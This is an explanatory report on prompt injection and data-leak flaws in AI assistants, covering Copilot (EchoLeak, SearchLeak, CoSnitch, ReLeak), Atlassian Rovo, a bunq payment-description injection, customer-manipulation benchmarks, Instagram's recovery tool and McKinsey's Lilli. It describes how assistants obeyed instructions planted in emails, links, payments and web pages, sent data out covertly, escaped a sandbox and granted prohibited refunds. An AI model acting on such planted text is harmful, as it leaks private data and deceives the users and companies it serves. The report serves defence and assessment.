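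Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun stripping the kind of link it had missed, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. The second measure protects more broadly because it keeps out the attacker's text whatever form it takes, but it also makes Copilot less useful. For example, a purchasing employee who asks what a supplier has written about a late delivery needs Copilot to read the supplier's email.

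Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. This is believable because Aim disclosed the flaw privately, and because Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service that forwarded the request, so it had records to search. However, Ravia does not explain what Microsoft searched for, and Aim said only that it was "not aware" of any affected customers.

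Customers would have had difficulty checking this themselves. The attack happened during an employee's legitimate request, so an audit log would probably have shown only Copilot opening an email, which is routine. The statement also covers past thefts, not exposure. Ravia thinks it very likely that any organisation using Copilot was at risk until the repair, about four months after Aim's report.

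EchoLeak needed no click, which was new, but it otherwise followed a familiar pattern, and Willison counted it as another example of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft's fixes mainly addressed one of the trifecta's three conditions, the ability to send data out.

### SearchLeak: an injection combined with ordinary web flaws

A year later, the data security company Varonis disclosed a different flaw in Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files within a company. Some accounts confuse this flaw with EchoLeak, such as Rescana's *CVE-2025-32711*, which gives EchoLeak as another name for SearchLeak. But SearchLeak has its own number, CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft assigned on 4 June 2026 according to The Next Web, and the attack began with a link that the victim had to click.

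The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to block it. Text in the link reached Copilot as if the employee had typed it into the search box, and Copilot acted on it immediately. SearchLeak's instructions therefore took the place of the user's own message, which the vendors rank above retrieved text in authority, whereas EchoLeak's had arrived in a retrieved email. A defence that screens only emails and documents would not have examined SearchLeak's instructions.

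The injected text made Copilot find an email and include an image in its answer, with the email's subject line in the image's address. Microsoft had a control that marked the completed answer as plain text so that the browser would not treat any part of it as an image. But Copilot displays its answer while it is still writing, so the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared, before the control took effect. This is a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

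The browser's content security policy should have stopped the request from reaching an outsider's server. But the policy permitted requests to Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Varonis used Bing to relay the request, as Aim had used Teams. Web developers had known about the weakness in Bing, called server-side request forgery, for more than a decade.

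Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three flaws. The injection put an image into the answer, and the two web flaws together let the data out. This is encouraging because, although nobody has a complete remedy for injection, software engineers know how to fix the web flaws, and fixing either one would have stopped the attack. Varonis recommends making output safe when the browser displays it, and checking every permitted domain for functions that fetch addresses supplied by users.

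Some services put sign-in codes in email subject lines, and Varonis stole one of these codes in its demonstration. An attacker could use such a code to get into another account. Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, so the same method could have exposed meeting notes or salary files that the victim could open.

### The password leak of August 2026

Varonis had first used the link technique against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack that required a single click, according to *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026). The company later said that the attack got past Copilot's guardrails by repeating the request. Its researchers wrote that they were surprised that the technique also worked in Enterprise Search, where they expected stronger protection.

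In August 2026 Varonis published a third attack. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a leak that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed a password. The date and details match Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), but Varonis identifies the product as Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A company that had bought Microsoft 365 Copilot and blocked the consumer version would not have been exposed to CoSnitch. A company whose staff had connected work accounts to the consumer version might have been exposed, probably without knowing it.

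When a Copilot Personal user opened an ordinary link containing a prepared question, the question appeared in the input box and the user had to press Enter to run it. Varonis researchers found an undocumented option that made Copilot run the question as soon as the page loaded. They learned of the option by asking Copilot why questions could not run automatically. Its answer described the protections Microsoft had put in place and named the option, which the researchers then tested and found still worked. An assistant's description of its safeguards is therefore poor evidence that they are effective, and it can help an attacker.

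Once the injected question ran, Copilot could use it to access whatever the user had connected, which could include Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Copilot can open web pages to summarise them, and the question made it open an address that contained the data, so no image was needed to send the data out. Browser controls would not have helped because Copilot made the request itself.

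Varonis also showed that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it consults in later conversations. When a user asked Copilot to summarize the page, the summary looked normal, but hidden text on the page changed the memory. Changing a password, the usual response to the theft, did not remove the instructions, so the user had to find and delete them in Copilot's settings.

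Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack.

### ReLeak, and the limits of repairing one path at a time

On 3 December 2026, the researchers who found EchoLeak announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. By then, the security company Cato Networks had bought Aim. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) places the new attacks a year after EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not need to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the attacks extracted data.

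One was an image request that Bing passed on to an attacker's server. Another used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and the data leaked when Microsoft's background systems processed the file. The third used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs. Microsoft runs these in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

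The table sets these attacks beside the earlier ones. A dash means that the finders' account gives no date.

| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Where the instructions were | How the data left | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Email | Image request through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | The link | Image request through Bing | – | Before 15 June 2026 |
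| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | The link | Copilot's function for opening web pages | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Email | Program run by Copilot | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Email | Link in a file that Copilot created | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
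| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Email | Image request through Bing | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The table omits another set of Copilot flaws, CVE-2026-24299, which a different researcher reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since repaired. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes them, including one that let an attacker extract data through a preview of web content.

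Repairing one path at a time still makes attacks harder, because the published methods no longer work and finding a new one takes skill and time. Microsoft fixed these flaws without requiring customers to install anything, and the finders of EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no real attacks that used them.

Microsoft's repairs were narrow, as the history of Bing shows. When Ravia published Copilot's content security policy in 2025 to explain the route through Teams, the policy already permitted Bing. Anyone who had then checked each permitted service for the weakness found in Teams would have had a good chance of finding it in Bing's image search, which Varonis used the following year. Within about ten weeks of Varonis's publication, Cato reported another route through Bing. Faisal does not identify the function involved, so it may have been a different one, but Bing was still forwarding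 data to outsiders after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak.

Copilot's new abilities to create files and run programs each gave attackers another way to get data out, which the repairs to links and images did not close. All three ReLeak attacks worked because Copilot treated a stranger's text as instructions and Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block it. Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits from that conclusion, but the repeated bypasses support it.

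These cases don't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Researchers examine it closely because so many companies use it, while flaws in untested products go unpublished. Nobody can estimate from these cases how many similar flaws remain in Copilot.

Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to repair the code interpreter, and about twelve to sixteen weeks for each of the other two ReLeak paths. During those weeks, customers had no way of knowing that the assistant they were using had a flaw. An assessor should therefore assume that there is always some way to get data out of Copilot, and ask what data it would expose. The customer controls most of that exposure through employees' permissions. For example, removing a finance director's access to old project sites limits the damage from both known and undiscovered flaws.

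### Labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts

Companies can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to an email or document and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. From January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was summarising labelled emails despite such rules. The fault, which Microsoft tracks as CW1226324, did not involve an attacker.

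The rule was fairly new. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that DLP would soon be able to keep Copilot away from labelled emails, but only those sent on or after 1 January 2025, so older emails with the same label were not covered even when the rule worked correctly. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), the feature also produced no alerts or audit records during the preview period, so administrators could not check whether it had blocked anything. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the block did not at first cover files in every storage location. A further Microsoft notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, announced its extension to all locations, including an employee's own device.

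The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and other folders appeared to be unaffected. Customers first reported it on 21 January 2026. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, a practitioner's article, quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company attributed the fault to a "code issue". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included the emails they answered, so Copilot could probably access some of the inbox's contents as well. Drafts can be more sensitive than anything in the inbox. For example, a manager might keep a dismissal letter there for a week before deciding whether to send it. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

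Microsoft replied that the fault did not let anyone see information they were not already entitled to see. This is plausible as far as people are concerned, because Copilot's search follows the employee's permissions, and employees can read their own drafts and sent messages. Nothing suggests that the fault showed one employee's mail to another or sent it outside the company.

Permissions already control which employees can read an email. A company adds a DLP rule for Copilot to keep certain text from the assistant even when the employee is entitled to read it, and this is the rule that failed. For example, the company may have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's documents. For that company, the breach happened when Copilot read the email, whoever saw the summary. Because the customer's own rule barred Copilot from the text, this was data leakage.

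Copilot also creates copies when it processes a document, because it stores its answers where compliance administrators can search them. People who had no reason to open a confidential draft could therefore have read a summary of it. An employee could also have pasted the summary into another message without going back to the original and noticing its label. These people might all have been authorised in some sense, but the company had chosen a rule that would have prevented the copies.

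The rule also protected against injection, because EchoLeak could steal anything in Copilot's context, and an email that Copilot never reads cannot enter that context. While the fault lasted, an attacker with an unpatched way into Copilot could have reached labelled messages that the customer believed were protected. There is no evidence that this happened. CW1226324 probably did little harm to most customers, but Microsoft's reply does not establish this, because it covers only permissions and not the reasons customers had turned the rule on.

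In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, the customer Banerjee (2026) asked how vulnerable the company's data protection was if a code error could undo it. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, answered, "Nothing can protect your data from code changes", and added that this applied well beyond Copilot and Microsoft. This is fair as far as prevention goes, since customers cannot stop a supplier from making mistakes. They can still detect those mistakes, and the first reports of CW1226324 came from customers.

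### Atlassian Rovo and the web search setting

Atlassian's Rovo is an assistant for companies that use Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores internal documents. Administrators can switch off its web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, found that this did not stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which an employee uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo collected tickets and Confluence documents, added their contents to a web address and opened it, which sent the data to the testers' server. When the user reopened the conversation, it showed the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

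Rovo had separate tools for searching the web and for opening a page. The setting removed only the search tool, but an administrator who wanted to stop data from leaving needed to disable the page-opening tool. PromptArmor also found nothing to prevent Rovo from opening an address it had just composed. A rule allowing it to open only addresses supplied by the user would have made this theft much harder.

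According to PromptArmor, the instructions could also come from support tickets, which many companies let customers write, or from data in other connected services. The testers also noted that Rovo displayed images from web addresses in its answers, which gave an attacker a second way to get data out, similar to the one in EchoLeak.

PromptArmor reported these problems to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number but, according to PromptArmor, then left several follow-up messages unanswered for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings in August. The evidence for the Rovo problems is PromptArmor's own demonstration, including server logs that show the stolen tickets, whereas Microsoft's acknowledgements and repairs support the main facts about the Copilot flaws.

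Another flaw in Atlassian's Rovo became public the same month. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack in which a single click on a link ran an attacker's instructions in the victim's Rovo session, without warning or confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Rovo's browsing agent then sent company data to the public web, and that Atlassian has fixed the flaw. This fix doesn't show whether the problem PromptArmor reported has also been fixed, so an assessor who asks Atlassian about "the Rovo leak" needs to specify which one.

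### Testing what a setting does

A conventional review of Copilot or Rovo in early 2026 could have recorded only true statements and still missed a serious security failure. The reviewer would have seen on the administration page that Copilot's DLP rule was on, or that Rovo's web search was off, and recorded the control as present. Copilot would still have summarised confidential drafts, and Rovo could still have opened an attacker's page.

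To test a setting, an assessor has to start with the outcome it is supposed to prevent, which for the DLP rule is a Copilot answer that draws on a labelled email. The practitioner's article on CW1226324 describes creating and sending a message with the Confidential label while the rule was in force. An assessor can extend this by placing a labelled and an unlabelled message in each mail folder, each about a different invented project, and then asking Copilot about both. If Copilot finds only the unlabelled message, the rule works for that folder. If it finds neither, the test is inconclusive, because the search may not have reached the new messages yet.

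The test result depends on which folder holds the message. In January 2026, a test with a message in the inbox would have passed, and the assessor would have wrongly reported that the rule protected the whole mailbox. The result also depends on the message's age, because the original rule did not cover email from before 2025. An assessor who knows these limits can tell the company which confidential messages the rule never protected.

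For Rovo, the aim is to prevent requests to outside servers. An assessor could turn off web search, ask Rovo to open a harmless page on a server the company controls, and check that server's log for the visit. The log is better evidence than Rovo's answer, because an assistant may answer that it cannot open a page even when it has a tool that can. The test uses no injection or confidential data, so a company can run it on a live system.

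These tests also need repeating. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, without any action by customers, and can introduce an error in the same way, so a test result from December may no longer hold in January. A short set of checks, run every week and after any announced change to the assistant, would have had a reasonable chance of catching CW1226324 before the advisory appeared.

They would not have found EchoLeak. Finding it took specialists who were prepared to search Microsoft's permitted domains for one that would forward a request, and few customers could justify that effort for a product they had bought rather than built. A customer's main protection against such flaws is to limit what the assistant can read.

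## Customer-facing assistants: a bank transfer at bunq, and customers who manipulate service agents

Copilot and Rovo serve a company's own employees, while an assistant in a banking app or an online shop serves customers, who may be the victims of an attack or the attackers. At the Dutch bank bunq, security testers showed how a stranger could use its assistant to deceive a customer. Elsewhere, customers have persuaded a shop's assistant to give them a discount, and outsiders have used a support tool to take over other people's accounts.

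### A transfer of two cents

The security company Blue41 ran the bunq test, and almost everything known about it comes from Blue41. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe transferring €0.02 to an account and putting instructions in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, the bank's software fetched the records and added them to the model's context, including the testers' text. The model followed the instructions, an indirect prompt injection, and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

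Anyone who can send a customer money can write in that field. An attacker needs a few cents and the customer's account number, which people give out to receive payments. bunq had filters against prompt injection, and they caught crude attempts with high confidence. The testers' text got past them because it resembled ordinary transaction data and became harmful only after the assistant retrieved it and used it to write an answer.

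Banks tell customers to distrust unexpected emails and open the official app instead. Here the message appeared inside the official app, in reply to the customer's own question, and it could mention real transactions. Customers also had reason to see the assistant as the bank's normal support channel. bunq (2025) announced that its assistant Finn, presumably the one Blue41 tested, had answered millions of queries, and CX Today cites bunq's figure of around 97% for the share of user support activity that Finn handles.

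The attack still depended on the customer believing the message and following its link. In the Hacker News discussion *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, tvissers (2026), evidently Thomas Vissers of Blue41, agreed that this was "not a one-click account takeover". The poster added that the customer need not ask about the suspicious transfer, since any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions can trigger the attack. Another reader objected that the sender of a bank transfer can be traced. That would deter some attackers, though not one who controls an account in someone else's name. Blue41 demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate, so nobody outside the two companies knows how reliably it worked.

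bunq does not appear to have commented publicly on the test. Blue41 later published a version of the account that calls the customer "a leading European bank" and leaves out bunq's name.

### What bunq may have changed

Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with the bank: giving the model fewer fields that outsiders can write to, separating data from instructions, restricting links in answers, and monitoring the assistant for unusual behaviour. They write that both companies then confirmed that bunq's measures had resolved the problem, but they do not say which measures bunq adopted. Willison complained about this omission in the Hacker News discussion.

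Removing the description field would give the best protection, and the assistant can answer many questions without it. Anthropic, in a case study of bunq's assistant, explains that a query about a failed payment may require the card's status, the account details, the balance and the transaction itself. The bank's own systems produce most of that information. If a customer only wants a list of transactions, the app could display the records, including their descriptions, without passing them through the model. Finding all grocery purchases is harder without the description, because it may be the only clue to what a payment was for.

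Allowing only links to the bank's own addresses would have stopped the phishing link in the test. Monitoring works after the model has read the hostile text, and might catch an assistant that suddenly starts including outside addresses. Blue41 emphasizes monitoring, which it sells, but presents it as one layer among several.

### Deception and the limits of the lethal trifecta

bunq's assistant probably met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta when Blue41 tested it, because it read account records and strangers' descriptions and could show links, which Willison counts as a way to send data out.

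If bunq had then removed every link and image from the assistant's answers, the assistant would have met only two conditions and passed. A stranger could still have made it tell a customer that their account was in danger and that the fraud department was waiting at a certain phone number. The customer would have called and read out a security code, without any data leaving through the assistant. The stranger might not even have needed the code if they could persuade the customer to move their savings to a "safe" account.

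This kind of attack does not require private data either. A shop's assistant that knows nothing about its users, but reads product reviews, could repeat a false safety warning that a competitor planted in one. Account details make a deception more convincing, but the attacker needs only a text field that the assistant reads and a user who trusts its answers. An assessor who uses the trifecta to look for data theft therefore has to ask separately what a customer might do after reading a false answer.

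The app around the model can provide some of the protection. Blue41 advises against letting assistants freely generate links or ask for credentials. A bank could go further by having ordinary code remove any phone number or web address not on the bank's own list, and by handling every login on a separate screen. It could then tell customers that the assistant never asks them to log in. These measures would not stop a false statement that contains no link or phone number.

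The same field could also have let an attacker act in a customer's logged-in session at another, unnamed bank. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the bank's app displayed the assistant's answers as active web content, which made this possible. The bank fixed the flaw within days of the report.

### Customers who bargain with the model

A customer who wants an undeserved refund can try direct prompt injection without hiding instructions in a payment, because the assistant already takes requests from customers. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) presents a benchmark of such attempts. It covers ten kinds of customer service, including airlines, banking, hotels, healthcare and video games, with ten hostile messages for each. In these messages, customers demand things such as waived fees, free upgrades or other people's records.

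Zhang sent each message to five models and kept only the first reply. The models had no tools, so they could agree to a refund but not pay one. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also judged every reply on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. A reply could score a 4 if it agreed to the request but admitted that the assistant lacked the access to carry it out.

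The table gives the attack success rates after Zhang's adjustment for differences between industries and judges.

| Model | Maker | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

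Newer models from the same makers have superseded all five, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing which model to buy now. But manipulation succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the older GPT-4o, which shows that a newer model can be easier to manipulate.

The differences between industries were larger. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline assistant and 28% against the hotel front desk. The rates were 13–17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop, and 2–6% for housing, healthcare and the second-hand marketplace. Each figure is based on only ten messages. The system prompts told the assistants to follow company policy, and in many cases to keep goodwill gestures "within caps", without stating the policy or the caps. A real airline would presumably give its assistant the fare rules, so 56% is a poor estimate of the success rate there.

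Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts for the model to combine was the most effective class of tactic, succeeding 26.2% of the time. Adding text to the end of a message to override the rules came next, at 19.3%. Giving the model a new role and disguising the request, for instance by encoding it, each succeeded 12.3% of the time. Telling the assistant outright to disregard its instructions worked least often, at 10.2%, so a filter that looks mainly for such commands would target the least effective class of attack.

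### Promises that cost money

A mere promise counts as a success because a company can lose money through what its assistant says. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. That post is the only source for the story. A Canadian case is better documented and involved no apparent manipulation. Yakin's *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations* reports that the chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used car, about $7,000 more than the dealer was willing to pay. The dealer tried to withdraw the offer, and lawyers became involved.

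Whether such an offer binds the company depends on the country and the circumstances. In an earlier Canadian case, a tribunal ruled against Air Canada and rejected its argument that its chatbot was something like a separate agent. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the decision as a sign that courts will hold a business responsible when its chatbot gives customers wrong information.

bunq has defended its own chatbot successfully, with the help of a log. In March 2026 Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled on a claim from a customer who had moved money into a savings account after the chatbot suggested it as one way to block an unwanted direct debit. The account allowed two withdrawals a month, and the customer could not get at all of the money for more than two months. The customer claimed €8,159.66 and argued that the chatbot had not mentioned the limit. The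 chat log showed that it had, immediately after making the suggestion, and Kifid refused damages. It upheld a separate complaint about a data request because bunq could not prove that it had replied properly. The bank had sent a password-protected answer, but had no evidence that the customer ever received the password.

### Persistent customers and agents with tools

Zhang's customers each sent only one message, but real customers argue, and many assistants can now issue refunds themselves. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such exchanges with simulated customers of an online shop whose agent had 33 tools and a written policy. The policy explicitly prohibited what each dishonest customer wanted. The customers could not see the policy, but they adapted to the agent's replies, for example by claiming urgency or saying that a previous agent had already approved the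 request. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires. The policy does allow the agent to refund to a gift card already on the account.

An agent failed if it used a prohibited tool or left the shop's database in an incorrect state. It could therefore also fail by refusing a legitimate request that followed the dishonest one. These attacks raised the failure rate by an average of 17.53% across six models, compared with four earlier attack methods. The rate rose by a further 17.01% when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest transaction in the same conversation. Two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried reduced failures by only about 8–9% on average.

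An agent should become stricter when a conversation starts suspiciously, but not more lenient when it starts in a friendly way. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests this and other problems in banking with 107 scenarios. Simulated fraudulent callers talk to an agent that has 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents. In one kind of scenario, the caller admits that some money is another company's payroll and then asks for a transfer between two accounts with the same owner, which would be acceptable without that admission. Four agents handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios securely, with one trial per scenario. An agent could block the fraud and still fail by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a human, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the caller got the money.

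In other FraudBench scenarios, the right response depends on one exact rule, as when a caller asks for a cash machine limit $10 above the maximum. A model has to find that rule, remember it and apply it even when the caller is persuasive. A line of ordinary code that compares the two numbers would enforce the limit whatever the caller said.

### The missing check at Instagram

An attack on Instagram in spring 2026 shows what happens when that line of code is missing or broken. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant to help people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers asked the assistant to connect a target's account to a new email address, and it then sent a password reset code to that address. The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. The attacks began on 17 April and Meta discovered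 them on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* put the number of people affected at 20,225.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a fault in separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account. News reports described hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta wrote that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta has an interest in defending its assistant, but its explanation makes the failure look more basic, because attackers did not have to manipulate the model if no check behind it would block the request. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that had it. Like the email check, it does not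 depend on what anyone says to the assistant.

Meta switched the tool off on the day it found the attacks and promised to repair the check before bringing it back. Some people need account recovery because they have lost the old email address, so under a strict check they will need another way to prove who they are.

### Reviewing a public-facing assistant

A reviewer can begin with the records that the assistant fetches and note who can write to each field. Payment descriptions, merchant names, support messages and uploaded documents all contain text from outsiders. Staff notes may too, if an employee has copied in a customer's words. The company can then remove every field that the assistant does not need for its tasks.

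The reviewer also needs a list of what the assistant may promise or pay, with amounts. At a car dealer, for example, the price in an offer should come from the dealer's valuation system, and the model should write only the sentence around it. The company needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each refund, because a customer can ask repeatedly or tell others how to get one.

The tools should enforce most of these rules. When the model requests a refund, the refund function should look up the order itself and take the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation. It can then reject a wrong amount or destination even if the customer has deceived the model. The table separates what such code can check from what still needs judgement.

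| Request | What ordinary code can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | The email address is already on the account | How to identify an owner who has lost that address |
| Refund a purchase | The order is the customer's own, and the amount, date and destination fit the policy | Whether the goods really arrived damaged |
| Apply a discount | The company issued the code, and it covers this order | Whether a complaint deserves an exception |
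| Raise a cash limit | The new limit does not exceed the maximum | Whether someone is pressuring the customer |
| Transfer between a customer's own accounts | Both accounts have the same owner, and neither is locked | Whether the customer said something earlier that makes the transfer suspicious |

A company can leave some decisions to the model if mistakes would do little harm, and send the rest to staff. For the suspicious transfer, the model could have a tool that places a hold on the account but none that removes it. A manipulative caller might then talk the model out of placing a hold, but could not use it to remove one.

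Rules in code are also easier to test. A developer can call the refund function with a prohibited destination, without involving the model, and see whether the function rejects the request. If it does, it will reject the same request every time until someone changes the code, whereas a model may refuse a dishonest customer's request in one test and grant it in the next.

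## Internal AI tools as targets: McKinsey's Lilli and the Binance theft

Ordinary code can limit what a manipulated model does, but that code can also have flaws. In February 2026, a security start-up's AI agent used an SQL injection flaw to get into the database behind Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. In October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the company's own AI tools to reach two engineers' computers. Neither company reported a prompt injection.

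### The flaw beneath Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli, a RAG system, in 2023. More than 70% of the firm uses it, and it handles over 500,000 prompts a month, according to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the start-up CodeWall's own account. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told the news site The Stack in early 2025 that Lilli finds passages in the firm's research, ranks and filters them, and writes an answer that cites the source documents.

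Paul Price, the founder of the automated security testing company CodeWall, had asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws, and it picked McKinsey. CodeWall gave its agent a domain name but no password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where Lilli's software accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them did not require a login.

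One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to the database. It took requests in JSON, which pairs names with values. A request might pair the name "search" with the value "retail banking in Spain", and the name "language" with "English". McKinsey's developers had handled the values safely, with the parameterised queries described earlier, so the database treated anything typed into the search box as data. But their code copied the names directly into the SQL command. The application normally supplied the names, but anyone who sent requests straight to the endpoint could choose them, and the database would run any SQL they contained.

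D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries cannot prevent this, because they protect values but not the names of tables and columns. Developers therefore have to protect every part of a command that an outsider can influence. They can protect names by comparing each one with a fixed list and rejecting any that is not on it.

CodeWall's agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the names it had sent. Over fifteen further attempts, it used the errors to work out the structure of the command, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent gained full read and write access in two hours, and Price put the cost at $20 in model usage. The agent then combined this flaw with a second one, in which the software returned any record whose identifier it received without checking whether the requester was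 allowed to see it. This let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the SQL flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. CodeWall benefits from this claim because it sells an alternative to such tools. The claim is still plausible, because McKinsey handled the values correctly, and a scanner that tried hostile text only there would have missed the flaw.

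### What CodeWall could reach, and McKinsey's reply

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text, in which staff discussed strategy, clients' affairs and mergers. It also counted 728,000 files, many with names that were themselves sensitive, and 3.68 million passages from the firm's research library. It found 95 configurations, including system prompts, for 12 types of model. That figure counts prompt and model settings together, though some commentators have since reported it as 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall writes that an attacker could have rewritten the system prompts, but does not claim to have changed any.

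CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March. McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day and told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. McKinsey added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

These accounts are compatible on most points, because CodeWall describes what its agent could have read, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been read. A tester can count the messages in a database without opening them, and CodeWall says it kept its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw. The agent did see some live data, including an employee's identifier, but McKinsey's statement covers only client information. The statement omits the number of exposed messages and does not mention the system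 prompts. McKinsey has not disclosed how far back the logs went or what they recorded, so it is hard to judge how well the statement rules out other intruders.

Outsiders cannot check CodeWall's figures either. D'Angelo notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests its agent sent, so the public record supports the type of flaw but does not independently prove every count or step. CodeWall describes 57,000 user accounts as "every employee on the platform", but puts McKinsey's workforce at just over 43,000. The difference may be former staff or test accounts. According to Price, McKinsey's security team corrected a draft of CodeWall's article before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but it did not necessarily endorse them.

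### Why a writable system prompt is a separate risk

An outsider who can rewrite a system prompt is more dangerous than one who can only read it. McKinsey stored Lilli's system prompts in the same database as the chat messages. The prompts determined how Lilli answered, how it cited sources and what it refused to do. CodeWall writes that an attacker could have replaced a prompt by sending a single request, without changing Lilli's code.

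One change to a system prompt can alter the advice that thousands of people receive, because the prompt is included in every conversation that uses it, whereas a hostile email affects only people whose assistant retrieves it. Lilli handled more than 16,000 prompts a day, according to CodeWall. A single change might not have affected all 95 configurations, but a change to a commonly used system prompt would have influenced many answers within a day.

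The model would also have treated the altered prompt as the developer's instructions. Training a model to rank those instructions above other text helps against malicious instructions in an email, but here it would make the model follow the attacker more reliably. Filters that screen documents and users' messages would not examine the system prompt.

CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have distorted financial models, or made Lilli include confidential details in answers that consultants might paste into a client's document. Small distortions would be the hardest to notice. Suppose an attacker added an instruction to favour one software supplier whenever a consultant asked for a recommendation. Each answer could look reasonable by itself, and each consultant would see only a few. Someone would have to compare many answers on the same subject to notice the pattern.

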